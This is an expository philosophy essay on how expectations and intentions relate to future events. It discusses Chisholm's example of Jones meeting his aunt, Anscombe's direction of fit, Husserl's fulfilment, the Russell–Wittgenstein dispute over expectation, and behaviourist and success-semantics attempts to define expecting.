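# Anticipation and Intentional Action: How Expectations Shape What Agents Do, and Whether Agents Are Identified by Their Deeds

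## What do anticipation, intention and intentionality mean?

Intentional action is behaviour that someone performs on purpose, usually for the sake of something that has not happened yet. Philosophers ask how a state of mind can be about a future event, and how intending an event differs from expecting it. Psychologists ask how expecting a result makes the body move. There is also a dispute over whether agents' intentions, and even who they are, depend on their states of mind or on their deeds.

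In *Perceiving* (1957), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm describes a man called Jones who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Chisholm's example includes only this expectation, but suppose that Jones is also walking to the station to meet her and knows that the detour will make him late for work. Jones then expects his aunt to be there, intends to meet her, and merely foresees that he will be late.

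Foreseeing something involves expecting it, so Jones expects both the meeting and the lateness, but he aims only at the meeting. If the office clock is slow and he arrives on time, his forecast was wrong but he has not failed at anything, whereas if he misses his aunt, he has failed at what he set out to do. Someone can also expect an event without having any related aim, as a porter does when he has seen the passenger list and expects the aunt too. An outcome that an agent foresees without aiming at it is a side effect. "Outcome" is the broader term, covering everything an action brings about, including results the agent never thought of.

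The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe begins *Intention* (1957) with three uses of the word "intention". A person may express an intention for the future, as when Jones tells his wife that he is going to meet his aunt; act intentionally, as when he walks to the station on purpose; or act with a further intention, as when he walks there to meet her. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word has a different meaning in each case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats the unity of the three as the main problem of the subject. As a working definition, to have an intention is to be settled on doing something, or to have an aim in doing it.

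Statements of intention and predictions can have the same grammatical form, as in "I am going to meet my aunt" and "I am going to be late." Anscombe distinguished them by the justification a speaker would give, rather than by intuition or introspection. The speaker would support the prediction with evidence, such as the distance and the time, and the statement of intention with a reason for meeting his aunt, perhaps that she has heavy bags.

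Finally, an action is intentional only under some descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. Anscombe and Donald Davidson both held that turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event. The person does the first intentionally and the second unintentionally, and the event counts as an action because it is intentional under at least one description.

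### Intentionality

In philosophy, "intentionality" means the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them. It is not the noun for "intentional" in "intentional action". Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, with the idea of a mind aiming at its objects as a bow aims an arrow; medieval logicians used *intentio* for roughly what philosophers now call a concept. A fear of dogs has intentionality because it is about dogs, even though having the fear need not involve intending anything. Beliefs, hopes, hatreds and intentions have it too.

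Modern discussion of intentionality starts from Franz Brentano, who wanted to define the subject matter of a scientific psychology. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) he proposed six criteria that separate mental from physical phenomena. According to the one that became famous, every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". In judgement we affirm or deny something, in love we love something, and in desire we desire something. Brentano held that no physical phenomenon has this feature. Later philosophers use "Brentano's thesis" to mean the claim that all and only mental states have intentionality.

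Brentano called the feature "intentional inexistence", which has misled many readers into thinking he was worried about thoughts of things that do not exist, such as unicorns. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that the "in" means "inside", so that the object exists in the mental act. When Brentano introduced the term, he did not distinguish between existing and non-existing objects of thought. He held that every science, including physics, studies only appearances, which exist in the mind and are signs of a reality we cannot know in itself. Given this view, it is unsurprising that he also placed the objects of thought in the mind.

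Crane's reading fits Brentano's 1874 wording, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* reports that some scholars find it too strong. Brentano himself later denied that he had ever meant it. He pointed out that it would be paradoxical to hold that a man promises to marry a being of the mind and keeps his promise by marrying a real person. In his later work, he described intentionality as something like a relation but not quite one, because one person can be taller than another only if both exist, whereas someone can think of a thing that doesn't exist. This arguably restates the puzzle more than it solves it, but this is the form of the puzzle that matters for Jones, who can expect a meeting that never takes place.

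### Chisholm's marks of an intentional sentence

Chisholm tried to make Brentano's thesis exact by moving from mental phenomena to the sentences we use to report them. He gave tests that a reader can apply to a sentence without any theory of the mind.

Under one test, a simple sentence is intentional if it uses a name or description and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything fits that name or description, or that nothing does. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes because both it and its denial could be true whether or not there are any honest men. "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails because it implies that there is a tub.

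The other test is for sentences that contain a whole clause. Such a sentence is intentional if neither it nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. For example, neither "James believes there are tigers in India" nor its denial implies that there are tigers in India, or that there are none. The condition on denials excludes some sentences that might otherwise pass. "He is able to visit India" does not imply that he will go, but "He is not able to visit India" implies that he will not, so Chisholm counts both as non-intentional. *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* finds that some of Chisholm's definitions are less careful and allow a sentence to be intentional while its negation is not.

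"Jones expects that he will meet his aunt" is intentional by the test for clauses, because it can be true whether or not the meeting takes place. "Jones intends to meet his aunt" also leaves this open. But "Jones met his aunt on purpose" can be true only if he had an aunt and met her.

Yet the last sentence does meet another of Chisholm's marks, the failure of substitution, which he took from the logician Gottlob Frege. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. He was the man who would succeed Truman, but it does not follow that people knew then that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. Similarly, if the aunt is the richest woman in the county, it does not follow that Jones met the richest woman in the county on purpose. The example of the burglar's light illustrates the same point. So although the two senses of "intentional" are distinct, substitution can fail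 in reports of purposive action as it does in reports of belief.

Chisholm used these tests to restate the thesis. He held that we never need intentional sentences to describe what is not psychological, but that to describe believing, wanting or hoping, we need either such sentences or special terms that have no use elsewhere. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" looks like an exception, but it is easy to translate. We can say instead that pressing the two keys makes the machine produce a slip marked "12". Chisholm claims that nobody has found a translation of that kind for sentences about what a person, such as Jones, knows.

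Niel, in *Intencionalidade e Compromisso Lógico-Linguístico*, objects to the whole procedure because it interprets mental concepts by means of semantic ones. The objection has some force, since Chisholm's marks classify our reports, and a report can be intentional in form even when the thing it describes has no mind, as with the cash register.

### Anticipation without expectation

The same worry arises with living things. A deciduous tree sheds its leaves as the days shorten, before the hard frosts arrive. In a broad sense the tree anticipates winter, but it would be odd to say that it takes winter to be coming. From here on, "anticipation" means any adjustment of present behaviour to a later event, whether or not the creature represents that event. Expectation also requires the creature to take the event to be coming, and what then happens either fulfils or disappoints the expectation.

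Many doubtful cases fall between the tree and Jones. Chisholm considers a dog that has learned to respond to a bell as it responds to food. He allows that physiology might one day describe the dog's condition completely, as a state that food reinforces and the absence of food upsets, without mentioning what the dog expects. He does not believe that human expectation could be described this way.

Philosophers disagree about which creatures have representations. Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Others, including Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, would attribute representations to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behaviour. Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation in terms of desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one in terms of drives, which need not represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which sets out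 these positions, also notes that a creature without representations might still be an agent of a more basic kind. Seeing an animal prepare for an event therefore does not show that it expects the event.

### Direction of fit

Expectations and intentions are both about the future, and both can go unfulfilled. Philosophers often use an example from Anscombe to distinguish them. A man goes round town with a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up the same, and Anscombe asks how each one relates to what the man buys.

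Her answer depends on where the mistake lies when the list and the purchases don't match. If the shopper's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing the word to "margarine". If the detective has written "butter" and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change the word. The shopping list expresses an intention if the man wrote it himself and works as an order if his wife gave it to him, but either way his purchases are supposed to match it.

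Beliefs and intentions differ in what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says is now called "direction of fit". The phrase was not Anscombe's. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) finds it in J. L. Austin in 1953, used for a somewhat different purpose, and credits John Searle with bringing it into the philosophy of mind. In Searle's version, a belief is supposed to match the world, and if it turns out false, I can correct matters by changing the belief. If I fail to carry out an intention, I cannot correct matters by changing the intention, and the fault lies, "so to speak", with the world.

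Suppose that Jones reaches the platform and his aunt is not there. The meeting he both expected and intended has not occurred, so the mismatch alone does not distinguish his expectation from his intention. But his expectation that she would be there now was wrong, and he ought to give it up. Her absence does not show his intention to be false, so he can keep it and try the other platform or wait for the next train. His forecast that he would be late for work is like the expectation, because it was mistaken if he gets to work on time.

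Anscombe placed the mistake in the performance only if the mistake consists solely in the disagreement with the list. Searle dropped that restriction and described the world as being at fault. But if the aunt missed her train, Jones's intention goes unfulfilled even though he did everything right, and it makes little sense to blame the world either.

Frost argues that Anscombe had no theory of direction of fit, because she was comparing a kind of mental state with a kind of event, a performance. Her successors compare two kinds of mental state and expect them to mirror each other. Frost thinks they do not, because beliefs ought to fit the facts, without qualification, but there is no moral sense in which the world ought to fit a person's desire to commit murder. He also rejects Michael Smith's attempt to replace "ought" with causes. Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when one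 perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist. Frost replies that a desire that the car be red now also tends to fade once one sees that it is not.

These objections count against building a general theory of the mind on the phrase. They count less against using it modestly, to ask where the mistake lies, if there is one, when a state of mind and the world don't match.

### Inner states or deeds

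Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that Jones intended to meet his aunt and not, say, to get out of a morning's work. Many look for the answer in his mental states. On the causal account, behaviour is intentional because suitable mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. Intentions are then inner states with a certain causal role, and it is natural to look for the agent's identity among such states as well. Other philosophers look to what Jones does and brings about. On the expressive account, an intention becomes determinate only in the deed that expresses it, and agents are who their deeds show them to be.

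## How can an expectation be about something that has not happened?

While Jones is still walking to the station to meet his aunt, the meeting he expects has not happened, and it never will if she has missed her train. Yet his expectation is already about that meeting and no other. He can say what he expects without waiting to see who gets off the train.

Ludwig Wittgenstein found this puzzling. "A wish seems already to know what will or would satisfy it," he wrote in section 437 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), even when the thing is not there. The same goes for an expectation and the event that fulfils it, an order and the act of obeying it, and a thought and the fact that makes it true. In *Wittgenstein and Intentionality*, Crane (2013) suggests that these cases puzzle us because we assume that a thought can represent something only by standing in a relation to it. Brentano faced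 the same difficulty with thoughts about things that don't exist.

One answer is that the expectation contains the missing event in some shadowy form. Wittgenstein challenged this by imagining that he sees someone point a gun and says "I expect a bang." When the gun goes off, that is the bang he expected, but it makes no sense to say that the bang was already in his expectation. If it is quieter than he expected, he did not have a second, louder bang in his mind to compare it with. The opposite answer is that nothing fixes what a state of mind is directed at until something ends that state. Bertrand Russell came close to saying this about desire. Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano's and the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience from the point of view of the person who has it), had already offered an account that avoids both answers.

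### Empty intentions and their fulfilment

Brentano used directedness to distinguish the mental from the physical. Husserl also wanted to use it to explain how the mind makes contact with the world, which he called "fulfilment" in the *Logical Investigations* (1900–01). He used "intention" for any act of meaning something as being a certain way, whether or not the person has decided to do anything. An intention is empty as long as the person does not experience the thing meant. When Jones thinks of his aunt on the platform, he has an empty intention. Seeing her there would fulfil it, and seeing a deserted platform would conflict with it.

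Some intentions of this kind do not concern the future. Husserl's example is a patterned carpet with furniture on part of it. We see the pattern as continuing under the furniture, but we do not expect anything to happen. Benoist, in *Fulfilment*, concludes that expectation is a special case of a more general relation between representing things in some way and finding them to be that way. With expectation, the outcome depends on later events.

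In his 1905 lectures on the consciousness of time, published in 1928, Husserl argued that perception contains a very short-range kind of expectation. Someone who heard only the note sounding now would never hear a melody. The listener must also be aware of the earlier notes as just past, which Husserl called retention, and already be open to the notes about to come, which he called protention. If a pianist stops one note short of the end of a familiar tune, we notice at once, although we had made no prediction and were not thinking about the future. With an unfamiliar tune, protention is vaguer. We couldn't say which note comes next, but a car horn would still surprise us.

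Jones's expectation is a thought about an event some minutes away, and he could have it with his eyes shut, whereas protention is part of hearing the melody. Later experience can fulfil or disappoint both.

On Husserl's account, an expectation only has to fix the conditions that an experience must meet to fulfil it. It does not have to contain the expected event. Benoist illustrates this with a blackbird landing on a branch outside his window. Seeing it fulfils the thought "I am seeing a blackbird" whether the bird is big or small, because the thought leaves its size open. The same conditions determine when an experience conflicts with the thought, which is why the deserted platform conflicts with Jones's expectation as directly as his aunt's arrival would fulfil it.

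Mill, Sigwart and others had held that a distinctive feeling of inner evidence guarantees the truth of a judgement. Husserl replied that someone might have this feeling when nothing in the world corresponds to the judgement, and that we would still have to ask whether things are as the person takes them to be.

All this describes what an empty intention settles in advance, but not how a state of mind comes to settle it. The moment of fulfilment raises another difficulty. Husserl called it a "synthesis of identity", as if we recognised the thing given as the same as the thing meant. Wittgenstein observed that we normally say "This is what I expected", not "This is the same as I expected." When the aunt arrives there is one meeting, not an expected meeting and a real one that turn out to match. Benoist thinks Husserl's idea has some use in unusual cases, where a person realises only as something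 happens that he has been waiting for it. Even then, he mainly discovers that he had the expectation.

### Desire as discomfort

In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell (1921) tried to build everything mental out of sensations and images, without treating directedness as a basic feature of the mind. On the common-sense view, a desire begins with the thought of something absent, and wanting it leads to discomfort and action. Russell admitted that logic could not refute this view, but he thought the evidence was against it. A bird that builds its first nest and rears its first young can hardly have the end of the process in mind. He concluded that desire is at bottom "a push, not a pull". Some discomfort sets the animal moving, and it keeps moving until the discomfort stops.

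Russell called such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle. It tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. Its purpose is the result that ends it, normally by bringing a period of rest, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts. Russell accepted that a river running to the sea shows something of the same pattern. We do not say that the river desires the sea, because physics accounts for its movements, and he thought we might stop attributing desires to animals too if we knew more about them.

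People often have beliefs about what will bring them rest, and Russell called a desire conscious when it comes with a true belief of this kind. The belief can also be false, because only experience shows what makes a discomfort stop. Russell describes a man who, after his lover jilts him, thinks he wants to travel round the world, though his original desire is for revenge. The East disappoints him until he hears that someone has jilted her too, and then tropical islands and Chinese art delight him.

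Russell treats expectation as a kind of belief. Someone who expects rain has an image of rain, or some words about it, together with a feeling of belief directed to the future. Perrin (2012), in *Le rôle sémantique de l'attente*, explains that this left Russell with a problem about time. When the rain falls, the expectation is already past, so one can only remember it and cannot compare the two directly. Russell therefore held that the sensation of an expected event comes with a "feeling of expectedness" linked to that memory. He added that the expectation must have enabled us to act in a way that turns out to suit the event.

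Wittgenstein attacked both accounts in *Philosophical Remarks*, which he put together in 1930. On the account of desire, a desire is for whatever ends it. He objected that if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, this account implies that he wanted the punch.

Russell's definitions give him a partial reply. A hungry man's movements tend to lead him to food and seldom to a punch, so Russell could class the punch as an interruption. He also allowed desires to be more or less definite. Hunger requires only food in general, but the sight of a particular piece of food can produce a desire that only eating that piece will end. However, the objection also works without a punch. Suppose a telegram is waiting for Jones at the station, saying that his aunt has decided to stay at home. His walk leads him to the telegram, he reads it, and his restlessness ends. On Russell's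 definition, reading the telegram is arguably what Jones desired, though Jones would say that he wanted to meet his aunt and failed.

Wittgenstein had two arguments against the view that a feeling of expectedness identifies what I expected. First, suppose I am waiting for one man but get the feeling when another walks in. By the criterion Wittgenstein attributed to Russell, I was expecting the second man all along, so I can't know beforehand whom I expect, and it is hard to see how I could ever be disappointed. Second, if I need a feeling to recognize the event I expected, I seem to need something further to recognize the right feeling, and so on without end.

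These arguments show that neither relief nor a feeling can make an event the fulfilment of a wish or an expectation, but they don't show that people always know what they want. Hacker takes up a remark of Wittgenstein's on this point in *Intentionality and the Harmony between Thought and Reality*. Someone who says "I don't know myself what I wish for" is undecided rather than ignorant, and needs to make up his mind. That fits a diner with a menu better than it fits Russell's traveller, who has made up his mind and is still wrong about something. Perhaps the traveller does want to travel, as he thinks, and is wrong only about what would content him.

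### Contact in language

Wittgenstein gave his answer in sections 428 to 465 of the *Investigations*. When I expect a friend, I may walk up and down the room and look at the clock. This is nothing like his arrival, when the door opens and he walks in. But while I wait I may say "I expect he'll come in", and the words "he'll come in" also describe his arrival. Wittgenstein wrote that "it is in language that an expectation and its fulfilment make contact", and he thought that we need no other link.

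In earlier notes, which his executors published as *Philosophical Grammar*, he had put the point as an identity:

the wish that p = the wish that the event p satisfies

He called this a rule for signs. "The wish that it will rain" and "the wish that rain would satisfy" refer to the same wish. Likewise, shutting the door is what we call carrying out the order "Shut the door". Hacker compares the two expressions for the wish with "vixen" and "female fox", where nobody has to find out what connects vixens with female foxes.

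An expectation is linked to the expected event whether or not that event occurs. If Jones expects his aunt to come and she stays away, the event that fails to happen is the one he expected, so what happens still bears on his expectation. Wittgenstein made the same point about colour. If I say falsely that something is red, red is still the colour it lacks.

Hacker sets out three claims that the young Wittgenstein wanted to reconcile. When I think truly, what I think is what is the case. When I think falsely, what I think is not the case. Yet what I think is the same whether or not it is true. In the *Tractatus* (1921), Wittgenstein held that what I think is a possibility, which may or may not be actual, and that my thought pictures this possibility by sharing its logical form. He later decided that he had misunderstood the word "what". If Jones expects his aunt to come and she comes, the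 questions "What did he expect?" and "What happened?" have the same answer. It does not follow that there is one thing that Jones first had in mind and that then happened.

### The parson with the mailbag

Crane accepts Wittgenstein's identity but denies that it is a complete account. He imagines expecting the postman to bring his mail, without knowing that the postman on Tuesdays is Mr Smith, the local parson. Crane is surprised to find the parson in his yard with a mailbag, but the parson's delivery still fulfils his expectation. To know that it does, one has to know that the parson is a postman. This is knowledge of the world, which someone could lack while understanding the word "expect".

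If Jones is expecting his aunt, and she is the richest woman in the county, then the arrival of the richest woman in the county on the train fulfils his expectation, even if he thinks his aunt is poor. Crane therefore distinguishes the object of an expectation, which is the event that fulfils it, from its content, which is how the person thinks of that event. He takes the notion of content from Husserl. He also considers the reply that an expectation of "the postman" is indefinite, equivalent to expecting either Mr Smith or his colleague. Crane finds this implausible, because his expectation that the postman will deliver his mail is definite.

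Hacker, answering an earlier version of Crane's essay, does not dispute that such things happen, but he denies that they bear on the puzzle, which was how someone can tell from an expectation or wish alone, before anything happens, what would fulfil it. If I wish for a good book, nobody can tell from my wish that a copy of *War and Peace* on Christmas Day would satisfy it. My wish did not specify that gift in advance, so there is no mystery about how it could have done so. Hacker adds that Wittgenstein knew of such cases. If I order a man to leave the room and he jumps out of the window, he has obeyed me, but to justify saying so I must add that jumping out of the window is a way of leaving the room.

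Hacker seems to be right about what puzzled Wittgenstein. Crane is right that we can't tell from grammar alone which events will fulfil an expectation, but the parson example does not show that the identity is false or that section 437 needs a different answer.

A more serious question is whether the identity explains anything. Crane asks whether a rule linking two expressions can fully explain how thoughts are about things. In another version of the essay, *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, he concludes that Wittgenstein's remarks provide "no solution whatsoever". Under the rule, if Jones's state is an expectation that his aunt will come, then her coming will fulfil it. But the rule does not explain what makes it an expectation of his aunt and not of her twin sister. Hacker thinks that a careful study of our linguistic practices makes all this intelligible, and that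 it is a mistake to look for foundations beneath them.

Crane prefers to start from the idea that an expectation represents what is expected. He concedes that this does not solve the problem either, since "representation" is arguably just another word for intentionality. Hacker denies that thoughts are representations at all. He argues that we can ask what a sentence or a painting means, but nobody asks what their own thought means. He adds that a representation must have features besides what it represents, such as the colour of the ink, whereas thoughts are "all message and no medium". This second argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who believes that thoughts have a medium in the brain. Hacker has not shown that we can do without the notion of representation, which Crane leaves unexplained.

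Animals are a particular difficulty for Hacker, who holds that the intentionality of thought depends on that of language. In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein allowed that a dog believes its master is at the door, but wondered whether it could also believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow. A defender might say that the contact takes place in our language, when we describe the dog as expecting its master and then the master as arriving. But we would still need to know what makes our description of the dog correct. An essay on Anscombe and Wittgenstein, *«Guaita, l'està mirant fixament»*, proposes that we can sometimes simply see what an animal intends by observing its behaviour. If we can see what a dog expects in the same way, then something about the dog, and not only the grammar of our sentences, fixes what its expectation is about.

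### Waiting for someone and expecting something

Russell thought that a creature could have expectations without being able to put them into words. According to Perrin, Wittgenstein missed the point of this because the two men were talking about different things. French has two expressions where English and German can use one. *Attendre* is to wait for someone or something, as Jones waits for his aunt on the platform. *S'attendre à* is to assume that things will go a certain way, as Jones assumes that the train will not arrive through the air.

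Jones knows that he is waiting, and he is waiting for a particular person. If she doesn't come, he has waited in vain, but waiting cannot be false. He also assumes that trains don't arrive through the air, though he has probably never thought about it. This assumption is general. He would notice it only if it failed, and it would then be a mistaken belief. Perrin argues that Wittgenstein had waiting in mind, while Russell was mostly concerned with assumptions like the one about trains. Russell's examples include a person who drinks tea from a glass, believing it is beer, and another who steps on what looks like a tiled floor and finds that it is a soft carpet. In each case the shock reveals an expectation that the person had not noticed.

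If most expectations are like this, the "feeling of expectedness" need not be an extra mental event that we have to recognise. On Perrin's reading, it is little more than an absence of surprise, so Wittgenstein's regress never starts. Perrin admits that Russell's text is far from clear on the point, and that talk of a feeling fits poorly with expectations that people mostly don't notice.

Perrin also considers the objection that the distinction makes no difference, because in either sense of the word, the event that fulfils an expectation must be the one the expectation was about. He replies that this states a logical condition without showing that our minds, which exist from moment to moment, ever satisfy it. That is a reasonable worry about whether we remember our expectations correctly, but it does not undermine the identity Wittgenstein describes. The identity holds even for the tea drinker,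 whose expectation of beer is the one that beer would have fulfilled. Perrin's defence also does not answer the example of the punch, which Wittgenstein used against Russell's account of desire.

Perrin's reading rescues Russell's positive suggestion about the expectations we don't notice. Russell suggests that to expect the train is to be in a state that causes behaviour suited to the train's arrival, and to feel no surprise when it comes. This would cover the dog as well as Jones, provided that we can say which behaviour suits which event without mentioning what the dog or Jones expects.

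## Can expecting be defined by how a creature reacts?

Russell's suggestion about the train works only if we can describe how a creature behaves and reacts without mentioning what it expects. Chisholm doubted that anyone could do this, but he thought expectation was the most promising case.

His reason was that for each expectation, one possible event would fulfil it and another would upset it, and we can look for the effects of either on the person or animal. A belief that Caesar was murdered need never be tested in this way. If philosophers could define expecting by these effects, they might then define believing and perceiving in terms of expecting, and Brentano's thesis would be false.

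The definition must not use words such as "believe" or "think of". It must not use "ready for food" either, because a dog can be ready for food that never comes. Introducing a technical term is not enough by itself. Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, imagines a psychologist who says that a dog has an "F-expectancy". The term does not help to define expecting if the psychologist can explain it only by saying that the dog expects food.

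### The bell as a substitute for food

Pavlov's dog looks like the easiest case. It salivates at the sound of a bell because the bell has regularly come with food. On one theory, the bell is a sign of food because it has become a substitute stimulus, which affects the dog much as food would. Chisholm asks how similar the effects have to be. If some of the effects of food are enough, then everything is a sign of everything else, since any two stimuli cause nerve activity. If the bell must have all of the effects, the dog must try to eat it, as the philosopher Charles Morris had noticed. If the bell must have the effects that only food can have, it must be food.

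More careful definitions have similar problems. The psychologist Charles Osgood required a sign to produce part of the behaviour that its object produces, because the two have occurred together. But Chisholm had never seen the President of the United States, so on this definition no announcement could signify to him that the President was about to arrive. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined taking something to be a dog as being in a bodily state that a person is in whenever a dog stimulates his senses. Being alive is such a state, so every living person would meet the definition at all times. Reichenbach then required the person to have all the neural properties that he must have whenever a dog stimulates his senses, but this made it impossible to see a dog and take it for something else.

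Patrick Suppes (1969), in *Behaviorism*, replied that experimenters never have to choose between some effects and all of them. A physicist who studies a magnet ignores the shadow it casts on the bench, and a psychologist can likewise pick out salivation and ignore chewing. Suppes added that Chisholm had left out learning. He proposed four conditions for the bell to be a sign of food. In simplified notation, with R for salivation and P(R | x) for the probability of salivation given x, they are:

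1. Before training, P(R | food) ≈ 1.
2. Before training, P(R | bell without food) ≈ 0.
3. During training, the bell and the food come together, and P(R | bell and food) ≈ 1.
4. After training, P(R | bell without food) ≈ 1.

This definition avoids all three of Chisholm's absurd results, but it does not settle what the bell is a sign of. A dog salivates at both meat and its smell, and the two arrive together, so the definition makes the bell a sign of both. It also leaves out what happens when the food comes or fails to come, although later events fulfil or disappoint an expectation. Suppes has defined the transfer of a response from one stimulus to another, which a dog might undergo without expecting anything.

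### Jones goes to meet his aunt

Chisholm preferred a theory on which the bell prepares the dog for food instead of standing in for it. After hearing the bell, the dog will react to the arrival of food differently from how it would otherwise have reacted. Borrowing the word "fulfil" from Husserl, he turned this into a definition of a sign, and in *Perceiving* he adapted it to expectation. S expects E to occur if S is in a bodily state b that meets at least one of these conditions:

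- b would be fulfilled if and only if E occurred;
- b would be disrupted if and only if E did not occur.

"Fulfilled" and "disrupted" need definitions that do not mention what S expects. Chisholm suggested defining "fulfilled" in terms of reinforcement and "disrupted" in terms of surprise, shock or a loss of equilibrium.

On this definition, if Jones expects to meet his aunt at the station within twenty-five minutes, he is in a state that meeting her would fulfil or that failing to meet her would disrupt. But if he meets her and takes her for someone else, he is as disappointed as if she had stayed at home, even though light from her reaches his eyes. If he meets a stranger and takes her for his aunt, he is content although his aunt is not there. The definition could handle both cases if it said that perceiving that his aunt was there would fulfil his state, but "perceive" in this sense is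 one of the words that Chisholm hoped to define using "expect".

Even if we allow ourselves the word, the definition fails when Jones is wrong about where he is. If he goes to the railway station believing it is the bus terminal, he may be surprised to meet his aunt there and unsurprised if he doesn't. So we need a clause about what he believes. He may also stay away from the station, and then he may have neither reaction. We can add "provided that he goes there" without mentioning his mind, but he might go only briefly and take no interest in his aunt. Then we have to add "provided that he looks for her", and even while he looks, a stronger desire may distract him.

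Chisholm concluded only that the presumption was in favour of Brentano until somebody produced a definition that worked. A series of failed repairs cannot prove that every definition must fail, but these all failed because how Jones reacts to an event depends on what he takes it to be, and he can be wrong about that.

Chisholm extended his concession about the dog and the bell to infants, and allowed that someone might yet show how to build human belief out of such simple expectancies. But it is unclear why these expectancies should escape the argument. A dog with a blocked nose may not recognise the food in its bowl, and a dog that hears the bell while chasing a cat may not care whether food comes. If we need "recognise" and "want" for Jones, we seem to need them for the dog too. Suppes argued from the other direction that if the simplest conditioning of a single-celled paramecium requires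 no intentional concepts, anyone who defends such concepts should say where they become necessary. He accepted that the boundary could be vague and still be real.

### Beliefs that make actions succeed

Frank Ramsey had earlier suggested identifying beliefs by the conditions under which actions are useful, rather than by how the creature feels when the event occurs. In his contribution to Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he describes a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey proposed that any actions might count as a belief that p if the truth of p is necessary and sufficient for them to be useful. He said this only of beliefs like the chicken's, and preferred to discuss the beliefs that people express in words or other symbols.

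Ramsey's approach asks what would make Jones's trip a success. If he wants to meet his aunt, walking to the station succeeds only if she is there. A stranger who looked like her might make him happy, but he still wouldn't have got what he wanted. Ramsey's approach therefore replaces "perceives" in the definition with "wants".

Chisholm made this objection to R. B. Braithwaite, who had defined belief in a similar way. He also gave the example of people who have gone over Niagara Falls. Some of them correctly believed that the water at the bottom was deep, and they wanted to survive, but going over the falls was a poor way to do so.

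In the 1990s J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's idea to beliefs of every kind and tried to answer both objections. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* sets out his three-stage account of desire. First, some desires are for whatever removes them and also encourages the behaviour that led to it. These desires then fix the content of some beliefs, and those beliefs fix the content of the remaining desires. Requiring encouragement deals with Wittgenstein's example of the punch in the stomach. Similarly, a pint of sour milk might end someone's hunger, but it wouldn't make them more inclined to drink one the next time they were hungry.

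Encouragement still depends on how things seem to the agent. If Jones embraces a stranger whom he mistakes for his aunt, his desire goes away and he is likely to take the same walk next time. Whyte therefore counted only results that would still encourage the action however much the agent's perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we cannot say what counts as an improvement without assuming something about what the agent wants. The improvement that matters for Jones is getting better at telling his aunt from other women, and we choose it because we already know he wants to meet her.

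The Niagara example raises another problem. An action usually depends on many beliefs, and one true belief may not make it succeed if several others are false. The standard reply is that a belief combines with different sets of other beliefs to produce different actions, and its content is what it contributes to the success of all these actions when the other beliefs are true. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) compares this to solving simultaneous equations.

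But an action can fail even when all the beliefs behind it are true. In Nanay's example, someone is right about which cupboard holds the cookies but cannot get them because the cupboard is locked. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay argues that we can act without this belief, as long as we do not believe that something will stop us. And if Whyte defines this extra belief as the one that would guarantee success if it and the others were true, his theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

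Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel tried to make the belief implicit by holding that someone who succeeds in an action is in a position to know that there were no obstacles. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, replies that this covers the wrong cases. A person who drinks from a flask can infer that it has no hole, but the theory requires the person who fails to drink because of a hole to have a false belief. Mellor and Bradley (2022), in *Conditionals*, connect success with a different belief, that I will bring about what I want if I act and will not if I don't. That belief is false when the cupboard is locked, but its truth amounts to little more than the action's success, so it does not help to explain what makes another belief a belief about cookies.

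Expectations also come in degrees, and people act on weak ones. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who half believes something and accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if it is false. Her bet succeeds if what she half believes is false, so the content of her belief is not the condition for the bet's success.

Nanay gives up the general theory and keeps Ramsey's idea only for the states that immediately guide bodily movements. This is closer to what Ramsey proposed, although González de Prado Salas thinks that unforeseen obstacles are a problem even for this narrower version. In any case, Jones's expectation is not one of these states. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* raises a further problem. A theory of this sort explains the truth of beliefs by the success of actions, so it cannot also explain success by truth. Yet we would ordinarily say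 that Jones managed to meet his aunt because he was right about where she would be.

### Defining all the words together

Chisholm's circle matters only if we have to define "expect" before we define "perceive", "believe" and "want". In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), David Lewis treats everyday psychology as a theory and defines its terms all at once.

We start by writing down what everyone knows about how stimuli, mental states and behaviour affect one another. For example, people who want to meet someone and expect her at a certain place tend to go there, and people who expect someone tend to be surprised by an empty platform. We then replace each mental word with a variable. A fragment of the result for Jones might run:

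There are states x, y and z such that a letter from his aunt tends to cause x; x and y together tend to make him walk to the station; and an empty platform tends to cause z when he is in x.

Logicians call this a Ramsey sentence, after the same Ramsey. The full version uses no mental words to define expecting his aunt as whatever state plays the part of x, wanting to meet her as whatever plays the part of y, and being surprised as whatever plays the part of z. Neuroscientists can then investigate which brain states play these parts. Lewis called his view an identity theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*.

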